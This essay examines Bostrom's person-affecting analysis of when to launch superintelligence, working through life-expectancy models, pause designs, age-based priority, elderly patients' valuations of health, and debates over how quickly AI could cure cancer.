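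Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if a popular movement against AI brought it about. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement to stop secret projects, and stricter enforcement might make the ban harder to end. He sees more promise in an agreement between rivals to briefly suspend large training runs while inspectors check that the main data centres are idle.

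One commenter saw a related problem in the formula itself. If the best choice for people alive today is to wait three years, and the people alive a year from now still have 40 years left on average, the best choice then might be to wait three years again, and so on forever. This won't happen as long as safety work continues, because under the formula the launch should come when the danger falls to a certain level, and after a year of waiting that point is a year closer. People can still procrastinate for reasons outside the formula. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water and keeps putting it off by another minute. He also points out that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to its successors.

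### A chance that all die and the certain death of most

In a note, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A critic in the online discussion used this to object to the simple model. Under that model, a launch can be acceptable even with nearly a 97% chance of killing everyone. A launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years must then be equally acceptable, because average life expectancy is the same. The critic argued that almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous, and that anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first one worse, since it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. The critic concluded that people should reject the first launch too.

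Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% danger acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he had added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. And when some people die while others live for centuries, the outcome is extremely unequal, which some egalitarians would mind even if everyone had started with the same chance.

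The critic answered that the same comparison works against the later models at lower levels of danger. With a starting danger of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing formula is after about nine years, when the danger is still 32%. Launching then gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 40 years would reduce the danger to 6%, but average life expectancy would be 507 years, because on Bostrom's assumptions most people alive today would have died by then.

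His distinction between killing people and letting technology advance does not fully answer the objection, because the certain deaths could also be a side effect of a launch. Suppose engineers knew that a new system would cause accidents killing 32% of humanity and would cure everyone else. Few people would describe launching it as letting technology advance. The appeal to equality is also odd, because it counts the fact that everyone dies if anyone does as a point in the gamble's favour.

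The objection shows that adding up everyone's self-interest leaves out something most people care about when they choose for a whole society. Jones's planner left out the same thing. But the objection doesn't show that the formula misjudges anyone's self-interest. A single person faces the same 32% chance of death either way, and the patient with heart disease may sensibly accept those odds.

The models also assume that death is the worst outcome. Another commenter argued that a nearly successful launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people controlled the AI and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch ended that way, and that outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable danger in the simple model would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that an AI that escaped human control might leave many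 people alive, so the acceptable chance of losing control could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

### Wishes that life-years leave out

Bostrom accepted the objection that a count of life-years misses people's wishes for happy children and a world that doesn't end. He answered that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of extinction that he had put off. When a commenter also mentioned the wish to live in a world one understands, Bostrom replied that AI might help with that, since most people already can't explain how the devices around them work.

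His answer about the end of the world is the weakest of these. An analysis for existing people ought to include what they want, and many of them want humanity to outlive them. Another critic suggested asking almost any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The critic was confident that they would call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die any sooner. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on future ones. The critic agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

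To add this wish to the model, suppose the average person values humanity's survival at V years of their own life, whether or not they live to see it, and that the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Using Bostrom's figures, the best delay is eight months if V is zero. It rises to about 17 months if V is 140 years, a tenth of the 1,400-year life that a good launch offers, and to about seven years if people care as much about humanity's survival as about their own 1,400 years. These longer delays follow from the wishes of living people alone, without counting the interests of unborn people.

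### A narrow premise and broad advice

Some readers objected mainly to how others would use the calculation, rather than to its mathematics. One commenter predicted that people would cite the careful calculation to defend a vague belief that faster is better, and would remember the surgery and harbour analogies but forget the assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible and said the same had happened with much of his other work. He would not claim that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thought its implications were still worth working out, since it might be part of a more complex view or one of several ethical theories that share a decision in a "moral parliament".

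Bostrom includes many caveats in the paper. Its title limits it to considerations for existing people, and he states in the conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared his abstract in February 2026, it included the person-affecting stance along with the statement that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting."

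In the conclusion, however, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating the condition that nothing matters except the lives of existing people. The working paper also says it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the online version says it "becomes plausible". The more cautious wording is better because, even on the person-affecting view, changing only the death rate from 2.5% to the 0.75% implied by the paper's own daily figure can turn an eight-month delay into one of 11 years.

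## The old and the young

Bostrom calculated the best launch date for an average person with 40 years left to live. He gave no figures for particular ages, but his formula also works with other life expectancies. It can be applied to three people in a rich country: the 25-year-old woman, who has about 60 years left, a 45-year-old teacher with 40, and an 82-year-old widow with eight. This example assumes that safety work removes 10% of the danger each year and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each person's yearly risk of dying is constant.

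| | Mortality hazard | Launch at once if the danger is below | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 25-year-old | 1.7% | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| The teacher | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The widow | 12.5% | 54% | none | none |

If the danger starts at 50%, a year's delay raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%. The 25-year-old has a 98% chance of surviving the year, so her chance of seeing a successful launch rises to 54%. The widow has only an 88% chance of surviving it, so her chance of seeing a successful launch falls to 48.5%. Both women believe the same figures and want the same thing, and the widow is no more reckless than the 25-year-old.

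The next table shows how many years of life each of them can expect, on average, if the danger starts at 50%.

| Launch date | The 25-year-old | The teacher | The widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| In 5 years | 913 | 875 | 532 |
| In 9.4 years | 983 | 910 | 359 |
| In 12.7 years | 996 | 896 | 254 |

The 25-year-old loses little if the launch date is slightly wrong for her. If launch came after 9.4 years instead of 12.7, she would lose 13 years of life expectancy out of nearly a thousand, and the widow would gain 105. A planner who maximized the sum of the three life expectancies would wait about five years, although none of the three people would choose that date for themselves.

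Assuming a constant yearly risk of death understates the conflict. In reality, a 25-year-old is very unlikely to die before middle age, and even an 82-year-old's risk starts below 12.5% a year and rises. If each person's risk doubles every ten years, with life expectancies unchanged, the best delays from a starting danger of 50% become 27 years for the 25-year-old, 18 for the teacher and a little over one for the widow.

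### Who is worse off

A planner who gives extra weight to people who are worse off has to decide which of the three is worst off. In the example with constant hazards, the planner's delay falls from five years to about two and a half if the widow's years count double, and rises to about seven if the 25-year-old's do.

Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting generally favours an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose if launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The younger populations of poor countries only partly offset this, so their people still have fewer years left on average. This answers an objection Bostrom considers, that younger populations might give the poor more years to live and so a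 reason to prefer a later launch.

Age itself is harder to deal with, because there are several ways to judge how fortunate someone's lifespan is. Bostrom discusses four.

| What makes a person worse off | Whose interests gain weight | Effect on launch |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, if medicine keeps improving | Earlier |
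| Not yet having had about 70 years | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let the person who receives it live to 50. If years already lived were what mattered, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, but Bostrom finds it more plausible that their claims are equal, or even that the 20-year-old's is stronger. The example is persuasive because both people would live equally long without the therapy. It does not settle what to do when one person might die at 25 and another has already reached 82.

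The third measure, total lifespan, treats the two children equally. Bostrom expects that if life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. Younger people would benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Far more people are well below 80 than well above it, so the young count on average as better off, and their wish to wait gets less weight. He says the result isn't obvious in poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

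This ranking depends on his forecast of medical progress. Without progress, the 25-year-old and the teacher would each live to 85 on average, and the widow to 90 because she has already reached 82. Medicine would have to add more than five years to the younger woman's life for the widow to count as the unlucky one. That is plausible over six decades, but a planner who doubted it would use the same measure to justify a later launch.

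### Fair innings

Health economists who study priority between ages have mostly argued for favouring the young. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, examined the idea of a "fair innings", the view that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, often put at 70 years. On this view, people who die sooner have been cheated, and any years beyond that span are more than a person was due. The idea concerns a person's whole life rather than their present condition, and it expresses a dislike of inequality. Williams concluded that it requires more discrimination against the elderly than a health service would practise if it aimed only to maximise the years of life gained.

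Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, derive the principle from prioritarian weighting. Their definition, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, is that if two otherwise identical policies would produce the same gain in expected lifetime well-being, one for a younger person and one for an older person, society should choose the one for the younger person. In a simulation based on American survival rates and incomes, they found that moderate prioritarian weighting gives priority to the young and makes income irrelevant. They consider this close to what ordinary people think about policies that save lives.

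Bostrom and these economists all want to help the worse off, but they disagree about who that is. One reason may be that Bostrom forecasts medical progress, which a table of current survival rates does not include. Another is that priority can go either to people with poor prospects or to people whose lives turn out badly. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) calls these approaches "ex ante" and "ex post". Bostrom compares how long people could expect to live without superintelligence, and by that measure the 25-year-old is doing well. But if a launch next week killed everyone, she would have had 25 years of life and the widow 82. A planner who looked at how lives turn out would see the younger woman's death as the greater misfortune.

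The case for putting the young first depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. Suppose a planner values a life at the square root of its length, so that each extra year counts for less in a long life than in a short one. Ten extra years then count 1.7 times as much for someone who would otherwise die at 25 as for someone who would otherwise die at 82. But if a successful launch gives each of them an average of 1,400 more years, the younger person's gain counts only about 11% more, because both would otherwise lose nearly all of a very long life. A planner who expects superintelligence to end ageing therefore has little reason to put the young first on these grounds. The reason is much stronger if superintelligence would add only a decade or two.

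The principle also has critics within health care. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) imagines both sides arguing. An old man who has paid for the health service all his life, and never needed it until now, learns that he is too old to be a priority. A parent learns that a child must go without life-saving treatment because the old man has paid more tax. Williams thought such arguments could go on forever, and proposed asking people how many years of life for one group they would give up to add years for another. Hazra, a population-health researcher at King's College London, and co-authors revisit his argument when 125 million people are over 80, and challenge the idea that long lives place an unfair burden on the young.

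The fair innings argument can also favour an early launch. Someone dying at 30 has a stronger claim under it than either of the two women, and that person can't wait.

### Whether life is a cup that fills

The fourth measure in Bostrom's list, which he calls the "full cup" view, goes further than fair innings. It compares a person to a cup that holds about 70 years, so that pouring in more adds little. Fair innings concerns what people are owed compared with one another, so if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. The full cup view would keep the limit at about 70 however long other people lived, because it concerns what extra years are worth to the person who lives them.

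The full cup view would greatly change the launch decision. Suppose that years after 70 are worth nothing and that the 25-year-old's hazard doubles every ten years. Without superintelligence, she can expect to live about 42.7 of the 45 years before she turns 70. A successful launch today would raise that to 44.3. If the choice were between launching now and never, the highest danger worth accepting would be under 4%, compared with 96% if all her years counted. A launch that also made her life twice as good would raise the limit to 52%. The widow's cup is already full, so the extra years would be worth nothing to her, and a planner would have little reason to hurry on her behalf.

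Bostrom argues that the view confuses age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. If those problems make extra years unattractive, the remedy is to remove the problems. Superintelligence might restore an old person's health and let them keep their friends and family. He sees no reason why extra years should then stop being valuable because the person has already lived 70.

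Bostrom is surely right about the widow. If she were healthy again and her friends were still alive, few people would tell her that her next ten years were worthless. Others may accept the full cup view because they think a life has a natural shape, with a childhood, a career and an old age, and that several more centuries would make it longer without adding much to it. Bostrom's argument does not address that belief, although it is hard to see why a life should be complete at 70 in particular.

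Fair innings could still be right even if the full cup view is wrong. Ten more years might be worth as much to the widow as to the younger woman, and a planner could still think it fairer to give them to the younger woman, who has lived for only 25 years.

### Asking patients over 80

Bostrom also cites a study of people with first-hand experience of old age. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998). They asked each patient to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. A patient who thought nine months in excellent health were as good as a year in their current health would be willing to give up three months of life.

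On average, patients equated a year in their current health with 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month in twelve to be in excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% of all the patients would not give up any time. Another 6% would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a year in their current health.

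The researchers asked the same question of the people who would make decisions for these patients if the patients could not, mostly spouses and adult children. A fifth of these people underestimated the patient's wish for more time by three months or more. The doctors and relatives of a sick old person may therefore be poor judges of how much longer that person wants to live. When the researchers questioned the surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up about two weeks less than before. Joel Tsevat, who led the study, told the Los Angeles Times that people may adapt to illnesses they once thought they could not bear.

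These answers are good evidence against the crudest version of the full cup view, which says that a patient of 84 should hardly care whether she has one more month or twelve. But the question compares two ways of spending old age, so the answers can't show how much a year at 84 is worth compared with a year at 30. A patient who thought any year after 80 was worth a tenth of a year in her youth could still have refused to exchange twelve months for eleven.

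The study also gives limited support to Bostrom's hopes for the old. If these patients value 9.7 months in excellent health as much as a year in their present condition, excellent health would make their lives about 23% better on average. Bostrom's standard case assumes that life after launch is twice as good, so most of the improvement would have to come from something other than curing their illnesses. The patients also weren't asked to gamble, so the study doesn't show whether someone who won't give up a month for excellent health would risk his remaining months for a chance of another thousand years.

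Patients also had to understand the question and speak English, and the study excluded people in hospice or psychiatric care. Only survivors could be interviewed a second time. *Elderly Persons' Last Six Months of Life* (2000), from the same hospital project, describes 417 patients over 80 who died within a year of the hospital stay in which they enrolled.

In *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010), a national sample of older Americans equated ten years in imperfect health with an average of 6.9 years in perfect health. They were giving up almost a third of their time, compared with about a fifth among the hospital patients. Such judgements can also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a study of 50 elderly people in which someone could call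 a condition worse than death and then, six months later, call it better than death.

The variation among the hospital patients may matter most for the launch date. The Los Angeles Times reports that the researchers found no correlation between the patients' answers and their age, sex, race or education. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly. Anyone who sets a launch date on behalf of "the old" is grouping people who would give up nothing for better health with people who would give up nearly everything.

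### Grandparents and grandchildren

The discussion so far has assumed that each person wants the date that is best for themselves. Bostrom thinks that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their parents and grandparents might roughly cancel out. He finds the net effect of concern for friends unclear, since the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not met many people yet.

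Caring about relatives can bring people's preferred launch dates much closer together, even if it leaves the average date unchanged. Suppose the widow is the 25-year-old's grandmother, the danger starts at 50% and their hazards are constant. If each values a year of the other's life at half a year of her own, the widow would wait about a year instead of launching at once, and her granddaughter would wait about six years instead of 12.7. If each cares about the other as much as herself, both would wait about three years.

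More grandchildren would change the widow's wishes further. If she had two, both aged 25, and loved each as much as herself, she would wait about six years. But each grandchild might have other elderly relatives who need launch to come soon. Adding up everyone's affections gives extra weight to people whom many others love, and nobody knows whether those people are mostly old or mostly young. Bostrom adds that if a planner gives more weight to the wishes of the old because they are worse off, their wish to protect their grandchildren also gets more weight, which slightly favours waiting.

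### Whether the calculation serves the living

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, DaystarEld wrote that it describes itself as concerned with everyone alive but takes the position of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". DaystarEld argued that a serious analysis for people alive today would estimate how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. Success on that timescale could benefit someone who is 30 now but would come too late for most 80-year-olds.

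Bostrom considers what would happen if ordinary medicine sharply reduced mortality, and finds that longer pauses would then be best. DaystarEld complains that Bostrom never says how likely such a fall in mortality is, although he models the progress of safety work in great detail. The main results therefore assume almost no chance of it.

A simple calculation shows that the 25-year-old has more at stake in that assumption than the widow. Suppose there is an even chance that in 30 years ordinary medicine will offer the same 1,400 years as a successful launch. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest danger worth accepting falls from 96% to 67% for the 25-year-old, but only from 99% to 98% for the widow, because she has little chance of living another 30 years. An even chance is probably too optimistic, but even a 10% chance would lower the younger woman's limit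 to 90%.

The criticism is also fairer than it first appears, because Bostrom's model gives everyone waiting for launch a mortality risk of 2.5% a year. People in rich countries don't usually face that risk until their seventies, and the median age of the world's population is only a little over 30.

### Leaving the launch to the next generation

A young population could instead be too patient. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may put off the launch again, as Bostrom warned, even though nobody is irrational or changes their mind.

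Suppose that the danger starts at 50%, safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, and the person in charge is 50 years old, with a yearly risk of dying that doubles every ten years. If she stayed in charge, she would launch after about 16 years, when she was 66 and the danger had fallen to 9%. But a new 50-year-old who had replaced her by then would be less likely to die in the coming year, and would prefer to keep waiting. If the person in charge is always 50, launch comes after 28 years, when the danger is below 3%. If the person in charge is always 30, it comes after more than 50 years. A succession of 25-year-olds would never launch, because their yearly risk of dying is already as low as Bostrom expects superintelligence to make it.

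These figures leave out any improvement in the quality of life, which would give even a 25-year-old a reason to launch eventually. Bostrom also expects that competition between developers would usually prevent endless postponement, and he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date. Powerful people are also not always young, and a series of presidents in their late seventies might launch sooner than most citizens wanted.

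The first 50-year-old could try to make her successors promise to launch once the danger fell to 9%. But they would have a respectable reason to break the promise, since by then another year's work would make launch safer for nearly everyone younger than her. If they waited until the danger was low enough for a 50-year-old to choose to launch, she would be 78 at launch, if she lived that long, and it would come 12 years later than she had wanted.

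## The seriously ill and the promise of cures

Bostrom says that the sick, like the old, should prefer an early launch, other things equal. Someone dying at 35 has the same reasons to hurry as the widow, and has had a much shorter life. But some people who could gain a lot from medical progress still want AI development to slow down.

In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that she hopes for delays and for GPT-6 to be a disappointment, even though she carries a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. She learned of the mutation at 20. She is now 35, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries, which caused immediate menopause and left her unable to conceive naturally. Carriers' risk of breast cancer reaches one in four by age 40, and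 her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45.

She knows Dario Amodei, who made the best-known promise of a cure. Fifteen years ago, when he worked at a laboratory that developed early tests for cancer, he advised her on how to enter the field, helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate, and warned her about cancer-screening companies that made exaggerated claims. He later co-founded Anthropic and predicted that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade, and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%.

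Pierson doubts that this will happen soon enough to bet her life on it. She argues that AI does best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can generate endless data and try anything, whereas cancer data come from slow experiments and from patients, whom researchers cannot experiment on freely. Most AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure and says she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did, but she worries about everything else they would do. According to *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), AI Brief's summary of the essay, she would wait longer for medical gains if that gave society time to deal with the effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning.

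These two reasons support each other less than they seem to. If AI will not cure cancer soon, Pierson gives up little by waiting, and the wider dangers don't have to be very large to justify it. If Amodei is right, she gives up a lot, and the wider dangers alone have to justify that loss. Most of the dangers on that list would leave nearly everyone alive. A dying person might accept a delay that makes human extinction less likely, but refuse one that gives governments more time to prepare for unemployment.

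Her title also describes a risk to her own life, but a delay would impose a similar risk on every other patient. Andreessen's manifesto equates blocking life-saving AI with murder. By that standard, and assuming the cures would have come in time, she is hoping for those patients' deaths and possibly her own.

### The case for fast cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that advanced AI would bring cures much sooner. He imagines AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't expect such AI to transform the world in days, because cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials take years.

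The estimate depends on where progress in biology comes from. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of it. He gives three reasons to believe that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often:

- A small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
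- Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects have often been small and neglected, so money was not what was missing.

Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data that humans collect. He is still very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time.

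Amodei's figure for cancer is ambitious even by this reasoning. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the United States had cut cancer deaths by 34% since 1991. Another century at that pace would cut them by about 70%, and a 95% cut would take more than two centuries. So AI would have to do more than repeat recent progress at ten times the speed. Amodei would answer that discoveries as important as CRISPR could bring far more progress than the average of the past 35 years. That is possible but hard to check in advance.

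AI has already helped with some narrower tasks. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, cites the MASAI trial, in which AI software that reads mammograms contributed to a 12% fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings. Early detection matters because almost all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. Demsas points out that if a cure means fewer people dying of cancer, better screening would achieve a good part of it. Such screening could help Pierson, who has not had breast cancer, but it would not help a man whose tumour has already spread.

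### What holds cures back

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, rejects the premise that medicine is short of intelligence. In a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, she says there are already more scientists than laboratory benches for them. By some estimates, medical knowledge used to double every 50 years and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat.

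This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The number of published findings can increase without researchers getting better at seeing which ones matter, and in Amodei's CRISPR example, a fact was in the literature for decades before anyone used it. Her evidence about what happens after a discovery is stronger.

Animal tests are a poor guide to how well a treatment will work in people. Javorsky says that more than 90% of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in humans. AI can suggest more molecules, but it cannot produce more patients to test them on or more tumour samples to study. Cancer researchers also have no database comparable to the one that made AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape of proteins, learned from data that scientists around the world had spent decades collecting. The United States does not even have a shared national collection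 of the genetic data and scans that clinics already gather.

Javorsky and Amodei draw opposite lessons from the Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, thinks two months would have been enough, and concludes that a very effective drug could get from start to finish in about a year. He thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Javorsky replies that scientists had been developing mRNA technology for a decade before the pandemic, and that people exposed to Covid-19 show symptoms within about ten days. Cancer and Alzheimer's disease develop over decades, so researchers usually have to follow patients for five or six years to learn whether a treatment has helped.

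Both are right, but about different patients. Suppose researchers test a drug on people who have a year to live, and it cuts their yearly mortality hazard from 1 to 0.1. After a year, about 63 of every 100 untreated patients would have died, compared with about 10 of every 100 treated ones. Researchers could detect a difference that large without six years or thousands of volunteers. A drug meant to prevent cancer in healthy carriers like Pierson, or to slow ageing, would take much longer to prove. Amodei makes the same point about ageing, and thinks researchers will need a faster way to tell whether a treatment works. Trials could therefore be quickest for dying patients, provided someone has already discovered a drug to test.

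Approval doesn't guarantee that patients get a treatment. CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, costs more than $400,000, Javorsky says, partly because manufacturers must make it separately for each patient. In December 2025, a British start-up called CellVoyant launched an AI platform that could sharply cut the cost of such therapies, according to Fortune's *cancer treatments* page. Some companies also abandon promising antibiotics before approval, because doctors would use them sparingly and sales would not cover the expense.

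Amodei is more hopeful about this stage. He argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. According to the sources Demsas cites, drugs cure 95% of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of people with the disease don't get proper treatment. Superintelligence might make the drugs cheaper, but it is less clear that it would make insurers pay for them.

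### When the cure comes too late

Bostrom assumes that mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds. Yet he doubts that the weaker AI systems that might exist shortly before launch would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. Superintelligence would face some of the same delays from trials and manufacturing. For the average person, with 40 years left to live, a ten-year delay between launch and cures would lower the highest risk worth accepting in the now-or-never model only from 97% to 96%.

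The man with a year to live is in a very different position. Suppose that a successful launch leaves his mortality hazard at 1 per year until the cures arrive L years later, and then gives him an average of 1,400 more years. His chance of living that long is e^−L, so his life expectancy after a successful launch is

(1 − e^−L) × 1 + e^−L × 1,400

years. The first part comes from the time he can expect to live while waiting, and the second from the cures. Without a launch he can expect one year. If x is the chance that launch kills everyone, launching raises his life expectancy as long as (1 − x) times the formula is more than 1.

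| Years from launch to cures | His chance of living to see them after a safe launch | Highest danger worth accepting, now or never | The same, discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 5% | 98.6% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 90% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 6% | 0.1% |

The 90% in the fourth row should not persuade many people. At that level of danger, the man has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the launch and then a 0.7% chance of surviving the five-year wait, so about one such man in 1,500 would benefit. Nine in ten would lose the year they had. The gamble looks worthwhile on average only because the rare winner gets 1,400 years and the calculation gives each of those years the same weight as the next twelve months. The limit falls to about 59% with Bostrom's mild risk aversion of 0.26, and to 16% with a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion.

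A lag before the cures arrive can make the dying man more cautious than the healthy young woman. In the now-or-never model, the 25-year-old accepts a danger of up to about 95% whether the cures take no time or ten years, since she will probably live to see them. If every year counts equally, the man's limit drops below hers once the lag exceeds about four years. If the lag is longer than about eight and a half years, he should also vote for the government's five-year plan on purely selfish grounds, because an early launch would put his last year at risk and offer him almost nothing in return.

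On Amodei's own timetable, most of the cures would arrive while the man's chance of survival is falling steeply, or later. Some would come earlier. If the cure for his disease were equally likely to appear at any time in the ten years after launch, he would have about a 10% chance of being alive when it did, and less than 4% if it took another year to test and approve. He might reasonably want to take that chance, because he has no better one. But it is far from the near-certain rescue that people imagine when they say that delay condemns the dying.

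A fixed lag between launch and cures changes who is harmed by a delay without reducing the harm. If cures arrive ten years after launch, a five-year delay harms people who would die without them between 10 and 15 years from now, many of whom feel perfectly well today. Pierson could be one of them. A launch today would bring cures when she was 45, the age at which her mother developed breast cancer, and a launch in five years would bring them when she was 50. She therefore has more at stake in the delay than the dying man, although he is the one people picture when they think about who a delay would harm.

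The government's plan might still be good for her. It raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 90%, so it lowers her chance of reaching the cures only if she has more than an 11% chance of dying between 45 and 50. A carrier of her mutation might well face a high risk of *developing* cancer in those years, but frequent screening should catch many tumours while doctors can still treat them. If she believed the government's figures, she could support the five-year plan without reducing her own chance of reaching the cures.

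### A risky drug and a risky launch

Doctors sometimes give dying patients drugs that regulators have not approved. If a doctor offered a dying man a drug with a 20% chance of killing him at once and an 80% chance of curing him, most people would think he should be allowed to take it. He understands the danger, he has little to lose, and if the drug kills him, nobody else dies. A healthy woman who would never take the drug herself has no reason to stop him.

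Bostrom's comparison of launch with heart surgery relies partly on that permission. It describes one person's odds well, but when the man chooses to launch AI, the same 20% risk falls on the woman, her children and eight billion other people. He cannot consent for them, however desperate he is. Pig-organ transplants are a partial precedent, because a virus might pass from the organ to the patient and then to other people. Regulators therefore have reason to protect the public even when the patient would accept any danger to himself, and that reason is much stronger when everyone could die.

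If each life counts equally, launching early enough to save a million patients justifies at most 0.012 percentage points of added danger. Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If AI prevented 95% of those deaths and had no other benefits, a year's delay would be justified if it reduced the danger by more than about 0.12 percentage points, and a five-year delay if it reduced it by more than about 0.6. The government's plan reduces it by ten percentage points. Curing cancer would be a historic achievement, but that benefit alone is too small to rule out the plan.

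The comparison with experimental drugs also counts against refusing to launch. The woman can decline the drug without taking it away from the man, but when she votes for a delay, she takes away whatever chance the launch would have given him. Neither of them can choose only for themselves about the launch, so the man's weak claim to impose the danger doesn't mean that she has a strong claim to make him wait.

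### Exempting medicine from a slowdown

Slowing general AI but leaving medical AI alone would make a delay less harmful. A September 2026 opinion column in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, argued against treating all AI as the same technology. By June, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, and in September it authorised a system that recognises heart attacks the usual criteria miss. A program that reads heart traces is not going to take over the world, so halting it would kill patients without improving safety.

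Most proposals for a slowdown would still allow medical work with existing AI. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that companies could stop building more powerful models while everyone kept using the present ones, which could still transform medicine. Pierson makes a similar point about the Atlantic essay's central hope. Her doctoral students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code, and she thinks researchers have yet to take full advantage of systems such as AlphaFold.

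Medical AI is harder to separate from general-purpose AI in drug discovery. The Townhall column itself cites an OpenAI case study, published the same month, in which researchers used a general-purpose model to look for antibiotics. The study is a good example of what AI can do for patients, but it doesn't support the claim that medical AI is a separate technology. Amodei's virtual biologist would be more general still. Any company that wanted to avoid a slowdown could describe its next large model, perhaps accurately, as a tool for medical research.

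Knowledge of biology is also part of what makes advanced AI dangerous. Pierson recounts that when Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in 2026, the company feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons. It temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology, which made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. An exemption for anything medical would have covered the abilities that worried the company most.

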